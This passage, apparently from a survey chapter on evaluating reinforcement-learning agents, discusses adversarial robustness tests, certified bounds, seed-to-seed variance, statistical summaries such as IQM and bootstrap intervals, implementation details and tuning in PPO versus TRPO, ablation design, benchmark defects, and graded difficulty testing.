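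Mohan and colleagues warn against calling the PPO agent on LunarLander robust, although it seems to benefit from being attacked. It had learned the task badly, with a best average return in training of 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC, and small disturbances sometimes happened to help it. Its performance collapsed under stronger attacks, but averaging over attack strengths hid this. PPO's perfect score on Highway is also suspicious. It stayed at exactly 1.000 under every defence in the results, including some that badly distorted other agents' observations, so the policy may hardly use its observations.

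Some of the defences did more harm than the attacks. Averaging the last three observations raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752 on LunarLander, but lowered it from 1.004 to 0.530 on Highway. A detector that replaces suspicious observations reduced DQN's score on LunarLander to about −2, far below its score under any attack with no defence.

Even the successful defences may look better here than they are, because the attacks calculate their changes from the policy alone, before the defence processes the observation. An attacker who knew about the defence might do more damage, as the new adversaries did against the defended versions of KataGo.

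### What a worst case is evidence of

Searching for failures can show that an agent can fail, but it reveals little about how often the agent will fail. The humanoid that fell within 33 episodes of a search falls only once in 110,000 ordinary episodes. An example of the failure is useful for repairing the agent, but someone deciding whether to use it needs to know the failure rate.

A failure's past rate is a poor guide to its future rate when people can cause the failure on purpose. KataGo's weakness almost never mattered until someone knew about it, and then one player could exploit it in game after game. In a program with no opponents, a rare failure is likely to stay rare unless the program's operating conditions change.

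An attack may also be unrealistic. The attacks in *RoAd-RL* need access to the policy's weights and control over its sensors at every step. They can also produce observations that no real situation would, such as a velocity that doesn't match the change in position. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only starting conditions that the environment can produce. A search over levels needs a similar restriction, because the worst level for any agent is one that can't be solved.

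A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, since a better search might find one. Ruling out a failure requires a certified bound, which is a mathematical proof that covers every disturbance of a stated kind and size. Suppose a policy chooses the action with the higher score, and in some state the scores are 5 for left and 3 for right. Suppose also that someone has proved that neither score can change by more than 10 times the size of the change in the observation. If an attacker changes the observation by at most 0.05, each score changes by at most 0.5. The score for left is then at least 4.5 and the score for right at most 3.5, so the policy still chooses left.

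Proofs can also cover whole episodes. In 2021, Kumar, Levine and Feizi showed how adding random noise to an agent's observations can guarantee a minimum expected return against any attacker whose total changes stay within a budget. For a given set of allowed disturbances, the three quantities are then in a fixed order:

certified minimum ≤ true worst-case return ≤ lowest expected return found by search.

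If the certified minimum is close to the lowest return found, the worst case is known fairly precisely. The gap between them is often wide, because proofs have to allow for combinations of effects that may never occur together. In the example with two actions, the proof fails once the observation can be off by 0.1, although the policy might still choose correctly at 0.3. A certificate also covers only the disturbances it specifies, so a proof about small observation errors doesn't cover delayed actions or an unfamiliar map.

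CVaR over sampled levels estimates how the agent does on the worst share of a stated distribution. It can be higher or lower than the certified minimum unless both cover the same conditions. CVaR is the most useful of these measures when conditions arise by chance and the sampled levels resemble those in use. However, it can't rule out failures too rare to appear in the sample, and an opponent has no reason to choose levels at random.

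## Too few training runs

An algorithm can fail in whole training runs as well as in single episodes. The same code may produce one agent that solves the task and another that never learns it, and if a paper reports only three or five runs, they can easily include none that failed.

### How the same code produces different agents

The seed determines a network's initial weights, so two agents with different seeds act differently before they have learned anything. The random actions they take to explore during training also differ. Because each agent trains on the results of its own actions, small early differences can grow. An agent that happens to find a reward will tend to return to it and collect more data about it, while a less lucky agent may train on data with no reward. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) note in *Let's Play Again* that unlucky initial weights or early actions can leave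 an agent permanently stuck with a poor policy.

In Mountain Car, the agent receives −1 at every step until the car gets out of the valley, and the standard version stops after 200 steps. An agent that has never got out receives −200 whatever it does, so its rewards give it nothing to learn from. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent learning algorithms, found that one of its algorithms either solved the task with a return of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. An early test with three seeds happened to include two failures and averaged −178.6. With ten seeds, the same algorithm succeeded eight times and averaged −144.9. If its true failure rate is 20%, about half of all three-run tests would contain no failures and average about −130.

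### Variation between runs and between episodes

Scores also vary between episodes of a single trained agent. To separate this variation from the variation between training runs, Clary and colleagues trained ten agents for each combination of three algorithms (A2C, ACKTR and PPO) and five Atari games, then ran each agent for 100 episodes.

In one combination of algorithm and game, all ten agents had a similar, wide range of scores. A researcher who recorded only a few games per agent might have concluded that the agents differed, when most of the variation was between games played by the same agent. In Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when the researchers combined all the agents, so the difference was between agents. In Q*bert, the games of a single A2C agent could fall into two clusters, and the overall average of 2,425 was among the least common scores.

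More episodes reduce one kind of variation but not the other. Let σ_run be the standard deviation between the agents' true average scores, and σ_episode the standard deviation between episodes of one agent. With N runs and K episodes per run,

variance of the reported mean = σ²_run/N + σ²_episode/(N·K).

Suppose that the standard deviation of scores is 10 between training runs (σ_run) and 30 between episodes of the same run (σ_episode). With five runs of 100 episodes each, the standard error of the mean score is 4.7. Running ten times as many episodes per run reduces it only to 4.5, whereas doubling the number of runs reduces it to 3.3.

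Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured variation between training runs and between test episodes on a task that involved finding and picking up a red ball in a small grid world. He trained two types of network, one with memory and one without, on the same 30 seeds, and tested each trained agent on 64 maps. He then repeated the test three times with new random draws for the agents' actions. Chance in the test episodes accounted for 25% of the variation in the measured gap between the two networks. Most of the rest came from differences between training runs, which further testing can't remove.

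The result was very different for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task, where chance in the test episodes produced 76% of the variation. To count as having acquired it, an agent had to score, roughly, at least 75% on two consecutive tests. Replaying the saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with memory.

Reveron-Fonseca also calculated how many runs per network a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference:

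| True difference | Runs needed, using final success rate | Runs needed, using the yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 percentage points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 percentage points | 43 | 369 |

The calculation uses the formula n ≈ 7.85 V/δ², where n is the number of runs, δ is the true difference and V is the variance of the measured difference between runs. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula assumes a normal distribution with a known spread, so its estimate of three runs is probably too low. The other numbers are specific to this task, small networks and one learning algorithm, but the inverse-square relationship is general. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same pattern in reinforcement learning for language models, where confirming a gain of 5 points took 16 runs per method and confirming a gain of 2 points took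 about 99.

More runs also don't make up for too few test maps. For the network without memory, Reveron-Fonseca found that 64 test maps were too few to estimate average success on new maps to within 5 points, regardless of the number of runs.

### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) measured how much results vary between runs. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs for each algorithm on each task. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. They defined a run's performance as its average return over all training episodes, so an agent that learned slowly scored lower than one that reached the same final level quickly.

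Researchers often summarise such results by the mean and standard deviation, which describe a normal distribution well. But only about 32% of the results were compatible with a normal distribution in a standard statistical test. Some of the others were lopsided, and some had two peaks.

The distribution of PPO's scores across runs had two peaks on pendulum-swingup, where the agent must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. About 30% of the runs failed, scoring near 0, and these scores fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean.

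A simplified example shows how a band can miss so many runs. Suppose that 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so the band runs from 193 to 927. It leaves out every failed run, extends above the best score, and has its centre at a value that no run came near. More generally, if a share p of runs score 0 and the rest score a, the lower edge of the band is

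a(1 − p) − a√(p(1 − p)),

which is above 0 whenever p is less than one half. The band therefore always leaves out the failures as long as they are in the minority.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose measuring the spread with percentiles instead. Their min-max interpercentile range, or min-max IPR-90, is

(95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (maximum score − minimum score).

In the example, where task scores range from 0 to 1,000, the IPR-90 is (800 − 0)/1,000 = 80%. An algorithm whose 5th and 95th percentiles were 760 and 800 would have an IPR-90 of 4%. The highest IPR-90 in the researchers' supervised learning experiments was 5%.

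They also tested TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 on 48 of the tasks. The average IPR-90 was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. Over the last 100,000 training steps, the values were 33%, 25%, 17% and 11% respectively, so differences in learning speed don't explain most of the spread. The comparison between algorithms is less certain than the finding that all four varied a lot, because they trained for very different numbers of steps.

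These averages cover only 21 tasks. The researchers left out any task on which at least one algorithm's 95th percentile was below 200, because an algorithm that fails in every run has almost no spread. The IPR is therefore useful only alongside a measure of the typical score, such as the median. The IPR also misses failures that occur in fewer than 5% of runs.

Tanaka and Mahmood recommend graphing every run's learning curve and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The usual graph shows the average across runs at each point in training, which can produce a curve that no agent followed.

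### What a few runs can miss

If each run independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that none of n runs fails is 0.7ⁿ. The last column of the table applies the bound used earlier for clean test episodes, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), to training runs.

| Training runs | Chance of seeing no failures if 30% of runs fail | 95% upper bound on the failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 63% |
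| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |

If an algorithm fails in about 30% of training runs, a third of laboratories that train it three times will see no failures. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of 25%. Testing the trained agents more thoroughly would not reveal the problem, because the runs that would have produced failing agents were never done.

Using too few runs can also make identical methods appear to differ. In the example with scores of 800 and 0, a three-run average can only be 800, 533, 267 or 0. If a researcher compares two identical methods with three runs each, the averages will differ 65% of the time, by at least 267 points.

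How much a failed run matters depends on how people will use the algorithm. A company that trains ten agents in a simulator can discard the failures and deploy one that works, provided it tests that agent again. The chosen agent's first score is likely to be too high, because the agent was selected partly for its luck. The selected algorithms in *RLDISCOVER* scored slightly lower on seven of nine tasks when their developers retested them. Failures are harder to discard when an agent learns on a physical robot or in daily use, because the failed run itself can do damage.

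### When three runs agree

A confidence interval is meant to show readers when an average rests on too little data. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used *CRAX*, a benchmark for agents that must complete a task while keeping a safety cost low, to measure how the interval narrows as runs are added. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks, with 20 runs for each combination, and expressed half the width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean.

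This averaged about 90% with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed only slowly after that. With ten runs it was about 5% on the easiest tasks but about 30% on the hardest, where an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and later runs scored differently. A confidence interval is calculated from the spread of the observed scores. If three runs of the earlier algorithm score 790, 800 and 810, the usual 95% interval for the mean is about 775 to 825. With 30% of runs failing, the true mean is about 560. A small spread between three runs is therefore weak evidence of reliability, especially on tasks where agents tend to either succeed or fail completely.

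### Summaries designed for few runs

Agarwal and colleagues developed tools for researchers who can do only 3 to 10 runs per task. Their main example is Atari 100k, a benchmark in which agents learn each of 26 games from 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most published results came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each and drew smaller samples from the results to see how much a typical paper's score would vary.

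Researchers usually averaged the runs on each game and reported the median of the 26 averages. This median varied so much that a reliable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs. It was also biased. The expected median for the algorithm SPR differed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100 runs, while SPR's advantage over its competitor was 0.08.

The algorithm CURL had appeared better than an older one, DER, because researchers had scored the two differently. Most papers report an agent's score at the end of training, but CURL's developers used a procedure similar to reporting the maximum score, which favours lucky results. If an agent's true score never changes but ten evaluations vary with a standard deviation of 10, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, it did far better than CURL's published result. Their own runs, scored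 the same way for both algorithms, also strongly favoured DER.

In place of the median, they recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), calculated from the scores of all runs on all games together. Take eight scores:

0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 9.0.

The IQM discards the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the rest, which gives 0.75. The ordinary mean is 1.64, mostly because of the single score of 9. The IQM varies less than the median from one small sample to the next because it averages half the scores, while the median depends only on the middle one or two.

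To show the remaining uncertainty, they recommend a stratified bootstrap interval. For each game separately, a computer draws N runs at random from the N observed runs, allowing repeats. It calculates the IQM of all the drawn runs together and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these IQMs. Drawing separately for each game ("stratified") keeps every game equally represented.

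On Atari 100k, bootstrap confidence intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The bootstrap only resamples observed scores, so if every run on a task succeeded, every resample will contain only successes.

A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For every score τ, it plots

F(τ) = the share of all runs, across all tasks, that scored above τ.

For the algorithm that scores 800 in 70% of its runs and 0 in the rest, the curve stays at 0.7 between 0 and 800, then drops to 0. A reader can see at once that 30% of the runs failed. Tanaka and Mahmood object that a profile over many tasks doesn't show how much scores vary on any one task, and that separate profiles for two algorithms on 59 tasks would require 118 curves.

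Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to re-examine published claims. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were meant to improve on. On Procgen, they calculated the probability that a run of the newer method beats a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several claimed improvements, that probability was only 50% to 70%, and for one it was 40% to 50%.

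### What the interval and the IQM leave out

A narrow confidence interval around a mean shows only that the researchers know the mean precisely, though readers often take it as a sign that the algorithm is consistent. With 100 runs of the algorithm that fails 30% of the time, the 95% interval around the mean of 560 is about ±72. With 10,000 runs it is about ±7, but the next run will still score either 800 or 0. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, but the spread between runs stays the same.

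A tolerance interval describes the spread itself, as a range that contains a stated share of all future runs at a stated level of confidence. Patterson and colleagues recommend it. One simple version extends from the lowest observed score to the highest. A researcher needs 46 runs to be 95% confident that this range covers at least 90% of future runs. With ten runs, the confidence is only 26%. Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals rigorous but harder to interpret than their own percentile range. However, their simpler measure doesn't widen when there are few runs, as a tolerance interval does.

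The IQM has a different weakness, since it discards the worst quarter of scores by design. On a single task, an algorithm that scores 800 in 75% of its runs and 0 in the rest has an IQM of 800, the same as one that scores 800 in every run. If 30% of runs score 0, the IQM is still 720, while the mean is 560. When the IQM is computed across several tasks, the discarded quarter may consist mostly of runs on the hardest ones.

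This makes the IQM a reasonable way to compare the typical performance of two algorithms, but a poor guide for anyone affected by the failures. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) prefers the mean for this reason, arguing that a measure of reliability should include the low scores. A performance profile or the 5th percentile is even more informative if there are enough runs to estimate it.

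### How many runs researchers can afford

The problem has been well known since at least 2018. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al.) showed that results could change with the random seed and with details of the code. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas et al.) used statistical power analysis to calculate how many runs a comparison needs.

It is unclear how much practice has changed since then, because there seems to be no systematic audit of the number of runs in recent papers. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the number of runs in a selection of well-known papers up to 2021 and found that five or fewer had been common since DQN. Jordan and colleagues cite several influential papers that used one, three or five. Recent studies of robustness have used three runs (Delfosse and colleagues), five (Chen and colleagues) and ten (Monette and colleagues), but three studies are too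 few to show what is typical.

Researchers also disagree about what to do. Patterson and colleagues favour experiments with many runs, to show how an algorithm's results are distributed. Agarwal and colleagues accept that many projects can't do that many, and instead ask for intervals that accurately reflect the uncertainty in results from a few runs.

Jordan and colleagues doubt that either approach is enough. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic environments, about 334,000 times per combination, and treated the results as the true distributions. They then drew samples of 10 to 1,000 runs and checked how often the bootstrap intervals missed the true values. When all environments counted equally, the intervals became reliable only with at least 50 to 100 runs. Telling similar algorithms apart could take hundreds or thousands. They estimate that researchers who now use a few runs would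 need at least 20 to 50 times more computation just to get reliable intervals.

They conclude that benchmark scores should not be the only evidence for a new algorithm. Researchers should also run controlled experiments on how it works, often in a small environment that takes little compute. Such experiments can show why a method succeeds, but they don't measure how often a user's training runs will fail.

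Jordan and colleagues' estimates are much higher than the ten runs Agarwal and colleagues found adequate, partly because Jordan and colleagues set a stricter test. They required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time, and they used the mean, which is more sensitive to extreme scores than the IQM. They also wanted to identify the best of several algorithms, some of which performed similarly.

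Researchers can detect large differences with far fewer runs. Tanaka and Mahmood compared DQN with Rainbow, an improved version of it, on five Atari games. Both algorithms' results varied a lot between runs, but even Rainbow's near-worst runs generally beat DQN's near-best. Three runs of each would usually have been enough to rank them correctly, but too few to show how often either algorithm fails.

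Faster simulators make larger experiments possible on some tasks. Tomilin and colleagues ran their full CRAX evaluation in two weeks on one graphics processor, and estimate that an older benchmark would have needed close to a year. More runs can't correct an unfair comparison, though, and in CRAX changing a single training setting changed which algorithm led on one task. Agarwal and colleagues expect benchmarks to grow more demanding as computers get faster, so researchers may still be limited to a few runs. In that case, they can still publish the score of every run, which takes no extra computation and lets others combine the results with their own.

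## Design choices that are never tested separately

More training runs can show that one agent beats another, but not why. IMPALA held up better than the other standard agents on the modified Atari games, but the researchers didn't test its training algorithm and its network separately, so someone who wants the same robustness in a new agent doesn't know which of the two to copy.

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one component of a method to measure its contribution. A score depends on many choices that a paper may never ablate: the network's size and starting weights, the scaling of observations and rewards, the clipping of extreme values, what the agent observes, when episodes end, the order of the training levels, the simulator's settings, and the amount of tuning. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, complain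 that papers seldom discuss such choices at length. Researchers also often compare algorithms written in different code bases, so a reader can't tell whether the algorithm or the code caused the difference in scores.

### How PPO's clipping got the credit

PPO's developers designed it as a refinement of an older algorithm, TRPO. Both try to limit how far the policy moves in one update, because data collected with the old policy become misleading once the new one is very different. TRPO limits the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. PPO looks at the ratio

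ρ = π_new(a given s) / π_old(a given s)

and removes the incentive to push ρ outside a range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is the clipping value. PPO generally scored higher than TRPO, and researchers widely credited the clipping.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine further details in PPO's standard code that the PPO paper barely described or left out. They include rescaling the rewards and observations, special starting weights, and a learning rate that falls during training. Most would work with either algorithm, so the researchers removed them from PPO and added them to TRPO. The table shows average returns, each from at least 80 agents.

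| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison uses only the first and last rows, where PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d. There are two ways to split that lead:

501 = −56 (switch to PPO) + 557 (then add the details)

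501 = 259 (add the details) + 242 (then switch to PPO).

Switching from TRPO to PPO changes the score by −56 points if it is done before the implementation details are added and by 242 points if it is done after, because the details help PPO more than they help TRPO on this task. Averaging over the two orders attributes 93 points to the algorithm and 408 to the details, but the average doesn't show this interaction, meaning that the effect of one component depends on the other.

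On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beats PPO by 224 points, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart (979 to 1,083 for TRPO and 785 to 827 for PPO). Yet Engstrom and colleagues write that the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to matter significantly once the details are the same. Some of the gap may come from tuning, because the researchers searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but took PPO's from the standard code. The experiment is strong evidence that the details matter, but weaker evidence about which algorithm is better.

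They also tested PPO without clipping, again searching for the best implementation details. It scored 831 on Humanoid, 2,371 on Hopper and 2,867 on Walker2d. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this version as indistinguishable from full PPO. That is fair for Humanoid but not for Walker2d, where the intervals don't overlap.

Clipping doesn't reliably keep ρ within the clipping range either. Each update starts with ρ = 1 for every action, so clipping doesn't affect the first step, which can be large enough to move ρ out of the range. In the paper's measurements on Humanoid, the largest ratios were consistently outside it.

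### Fifty choices in one program

Andrychowicz and colleagues implemented more than 50 design choices in a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. One of the most important choices, which papers rarely mention, was starting the policy network with smaller weights in its last layer. This makes the first actions almost independent of the observations, and it raised performance on Humanoid by 66%.

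Some choices improved performance on one robot and reduced it on another. Normalising the value function, the network's estimate of future return, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly reduced performance on Walker2d. An ablation on only one of these robots would therefore be a poor guide to the others. Clipping the value function's updates, one of the nine details in PPO's code, hurt performance at every threshold tested.

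The core algorithm mattered too. PPO's rule for updating the policy beat the other five on four of the robots and was among the best on the fifth. The comparison did not include TRPO, and it may have favoured PPO because most other settings stayed close to PPO's defaults.

### Choices in the benchmark itself

Two papers can also use the same algorithm and the same game but train on different versions of the task. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers define their algorithms mathematically but rarely state how the benchmark software corresponds to the mathematics. His example is Atari, where the software by default repeats each action for four frames and shows the agent the last four observations. Changing either number greatly affected DQN's score.

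Libraries differ in when they end an episode. When the player loses one of several lives, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode by default, whereas Gymnasium and Dopamine continue until the game is over. Castro found that this setting, too, could greatly change DQN's performance. Most implementations also clip rewards to between −1 and 1 during training, so an event worth 1 point and one worth 1,000 give the agent the same reward.

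*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* considers the treatment of time limits the most consequential detail. Suppose a cart-pole agent earns a reward of 1 per step and discounts each later reward by a further factor of 0.99. A policy that could balance the pole forever then has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the program treats the 500-step limit as a fall, it counts no reward after that step, and the agent learns a value of 1 for the last step instead of 100. The error spreads to the estimates for earlier steps.

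The same survey cites a list of 37 details that researchers need to reproduce PPO's results on Atari. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the implementation is part of the algorithm. Scores reported for "PPO" in two papers may therefore come from two different methods.

### How unequal tuning creates a ranking

Suppose two methods are identical, and each setting of their hyperparameters gives a different score. Researchers try 20 random settings for their own method and one for the baseline. Each of the 21 settings is equally likely to be the best, so the researchers' method wins with probability 20/21, or about 95%. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 10, its expected lead is almost 19 points. Repeating the winning run with new seeds won't remove the lead, because the chosen setting really is better, but it would be a mistake to credit the method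 for it.

Castro recalls that the SimPLe algorithm was reported to outperform Rainbow on Atari 100k, but that other researchers later showed that a properly tuned Rainbow was significantly stronger.

Giving every method the same settings doesn't solve the problem. Tomilin and colleagues' main comparison on the safety benchmark CRAX used shared settings based on defaults tuned for walking robots without safety limits. On the easiest level of Point Push, where an agent pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards, FOCOPS had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the cost limit. The researchers then varied one setting at a time, with three training runs each. The entropy bonus in the table rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, which encourages exploration.

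| Setting on Point Push | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared settings (clipping value 0.3, entropy bonus 0.005) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clipping value lowered to 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | Not used |
| Entropy bonus raised to 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

Lowering the clipping value moved all three PPO-based methods from well behind FOCOPS to well ahead of it. FOCOPS doesn't use this kind of clipping, so a poor default could only hurt the other methods. The entropy bonus is an even clearer example, because raising it for every method also reverses the ranking, so no single value would be neutral.

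FOCOPS also improves with tuning. In a separate set of longer runs, changing one of its own settings raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2. The best available comparison is therefore about 71 for FOCOPS against 81, though the training lengths differ and nobody tuned several settings together. Two of the three improved methods also slightly exceeded the cost limit of 25 (25.1 and 25.9), so only PPOLag would have beaten FOCOPS under the benchmark's rule.

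Even the benchmark's reference score was probably too low. Tomilin and colleagues included ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, to show roughly how much reward was available without safety limits. It scored 64.5 in the main comparison, less than the safety-limited methods scored with a better clipping value.

### Easy levels or a full curriculum

A curriculum determines which levels an agent trains on, usually starting with easy ones. If it works better than training on uniformly random levels, the reason might be its method of selecting levels or just that it includes easy ones. Gilewicz and colleagues separated these explanations in a benchmark that compares fourteen ways of choosing training terrain for four-legged robots.

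The full curriculum raises a level's difficulty when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and lowers it when the robots don't get far. One control trains only on easy levels, with every terrain feature shrunk to a tenth of its sampled size. Another draws each level's difficulty at random and never adapts it. The table shows success rates for the Unitree Go1, averaged over five training runs. The held-out terrain consists of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks, which no method trained on.

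| Training levels | Flat ground | Random terrain, difficulty 0.25 | Random terrain, difficulty 0.5 | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 65.7% | 34.9% | 18.8% | 30.2% |
| Easy only | 69.3% | 61.6% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Random difficulty | 68.4% | 61.2% | 48.1% | 42.5% |
| Full curriculum | 68.6% | 62.3% | 50.6% | 45.8% |

At difficulty 0.25, the full curriculum beats uniform training by 27.4 points, and training on easy levels alone achieves 26.7 of them. On held-out terrain, the full curriculum beats easy levels alone by 7.2 points. The control with random difficulty accounts for 3.9 of those points, which leaves 3.3 for adapting difficulty to the robot's progress. A researcher who tested only at difficulty 0.25 could reasonably conclude that everything beyond the easy levels is unnecessary.

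Tests on flat ground couldn't have shown any of this, because all the methods score close to the maximum there. Some of the movement commands involve so much turning that even a perfect walker would reach the required distance only about 70% of the time.

The pattern was stronger on another robot, Google's Barkour. Training on easy levels and training on the full curriculum gave almost equal results at difficulty 0.25 (59.5% and 60.1%), but very different results on held-out terrain (28.3% and 42.8%). Researchers should repeat ablations under hard conditions, including conditions that differ in kind from those in training, because a component that contributes nothing in the nominal case may be the one that makes an agent robust.

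### A table of components and difficulty

The invented results below show how to present such an ablation. A cart-pole agent has two additions, a memory of recent observations and training with randomly delayed actions. The researcher trains all four combinations and tests the frozen policies at three levels of delay.

| Version | No delay | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
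| Memory only | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Random delays only | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

An ablation without delay would suggest that both additions are useless. With a long delay, together they raise the success rate by 0.60. Removing the memory from the full agent costs 0.40, and removing the random delays costs 0.58. These losses add up to 0.98, more than the whole gain, because each addition depends on the other. A memory can help the agent detect a delay only if training has taught it how to respond. The size of the interaction is

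both − memory only − random delays only + neither = 0.70 − 0.12 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.38.

Many ablations remove one part at a time from the finished method. This leaves out the first row, so readers can't see that the memory adds only 0.02 by itself.

With ten training runs per version, this table takes 40 runs, regardless of how many levels of delay it includes. Most methods in the quadruped benchmark took 0.5 to 0.9 GPU-hours per run, so 40 such runs would take 20 to 36 GPU-hours.

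### Cheaper designs

Each additional component doubles the number of combinations to test. Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test every combination of only four of the nine details. With five runs for each of the 16 combinations, they trained 80 agents per task, on top of a search for the best learning rate for each combination. Testing all nine details would have taken 512 combinations and 2,560 agents per task.

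Removing one of the nine components at a time requires only ten versions, but it misses interactions between components and uses the runs inefficiently. With 80 agents and four components, this design has five versions of 16 agents each, so every comparison is 16 against 16. Dividing the same 80 agents evenly among all 16 combinations puts each component in 40 agents and leaves it out of the other 40, so every agent contributes to the estimate for every component.

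Statisticians use fractional factorial designs, which test a balanced selection of the combinations. For nine components that can each be switched on or off, a design can use 32 combinations instead of all 512. It can still separate each component's average effect from the interactions between pairs, though it can't separate some of those interactions from each other. This works only if interactions among three or more components are small.

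Averages over many combinations can be misleading if most of them are bad. When Andrychowicz and colleagues drew all their choices at random, the agents learned little or nothing. The researchers therefore varied one group of related choices at a time, such as those about the network, and kept the rest at good values. They included the learning rate in every group because it probably interacts with many other choices.

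The study judged each option by the 95th percentile of the scores among all settings that used it. This is roughly the best result a researcher could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group, so each option has a fair chance of being combined with choices that suit it. The method misses interactions between choices in different groups. It is also a poor measure of reliability, because the score for each setting was the median of three runs, which hides a single failed run.

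### Ablations that don't remove what they should

All these designs assume that switching off a component removes it. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) reports a case where this assumption failed. The software simulates five agents that assign electric cars to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. It had a switch for a correction to the reward, but the clipping that belonged to the correction stayed on when the switch was off, so the "off" version was not the original method.

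They found four other defects, none of which crashed the program:

- The agents and the environment shared a random-number generator. DQN used more random numbers than simpler agents did, so the same seed produced different station failures for different agents.
- The program divided a distance by a scaling factor twice, which shrank one reward term to at most a ten-thousandth of its intended size.
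- It counted a rejected car again at every time step. In one set of runs it recorded an average of 9,402 rejections per episode, with only 75 cars.
- The documentation described 17 inputs to the network, but the network received 13. Agents trained with 13 and 17 inputs chose different actions in about 16% of the states tested.

Moumni and colleagues turned these findings into eight quick checks. For example, two agents with the same seed should face identical events in the environment, switching a correction off should reproduce the old results exactly, and a known input should produce a reward term of the expected size.

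To see whether the shared generator had affected an earlier ablation, they repeated part of it in 56 runs, with and without the defect. Station failures differed in all 28 matched pairs, but correcting the defect did not detectably change the ablation's result. This is only mildly reassuring. With seven seeds, the smallest p-value their test can produce is 2/2⁷, or about 0.016, whereas the correction for eight comparisons required 0.006 or less. Even a perfectly consistent effect would have failed. (The smallest p-value they found was 0.22, so there was no hint of one.)

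When the researchers later revised the software, three of the checks exposed two new defects, and the researchers found three more defects that the checklist didn't cover. All ten defects come from a single project, so it isn't known how common such defects are elsewhere.

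## How to test agents at graded levels of difficulty

Some weaknesses appear only when conditions are harder than the nominal case. Testing in one very hard condition isn't enough, because it can't distinguish between agents that all fail there. In graded testing, a researcher runs the same frozen policy at several distances from the nominal case and reports a curve of J against difficulty instead of a single score.

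Many existing graded suites grade something other than a frozen policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) varied the size of simulated mazes, and success in unseen mazes fell from 99.5% at size 7 to 79.8% at size 13. It appears to have trained new agents for each size, so the decline shows that larger mazes are harder to learn, not how one policy's performance changes as mazes grow. Schaarschmidt and colleagues graded the experiment itself in seven classes, from one fixed task with one fixed seed to randomised tasks outside the training distribution. Packer and colleagues came closer to a graded test with their default, moderate and extreme ranges, though these provide only three steps.

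### The procedure

1. Choose parameters that vary where the agent will work, such as delay, motor strength or slope. Varying one that never changes in use makes the test harder but no more relevant.
2. Give each parameter a range, from its nominal value to the most extreme value the agent should handle.
3. Place every condition on a scale by its distance from the nominal case, for example with d = 0 for the nominal case and d = 1 for the full range.
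4. Check that some controller can succeed at each level.
5. Freeze the policy, so that it can't learn from the easy levels on its way to the hard ones.
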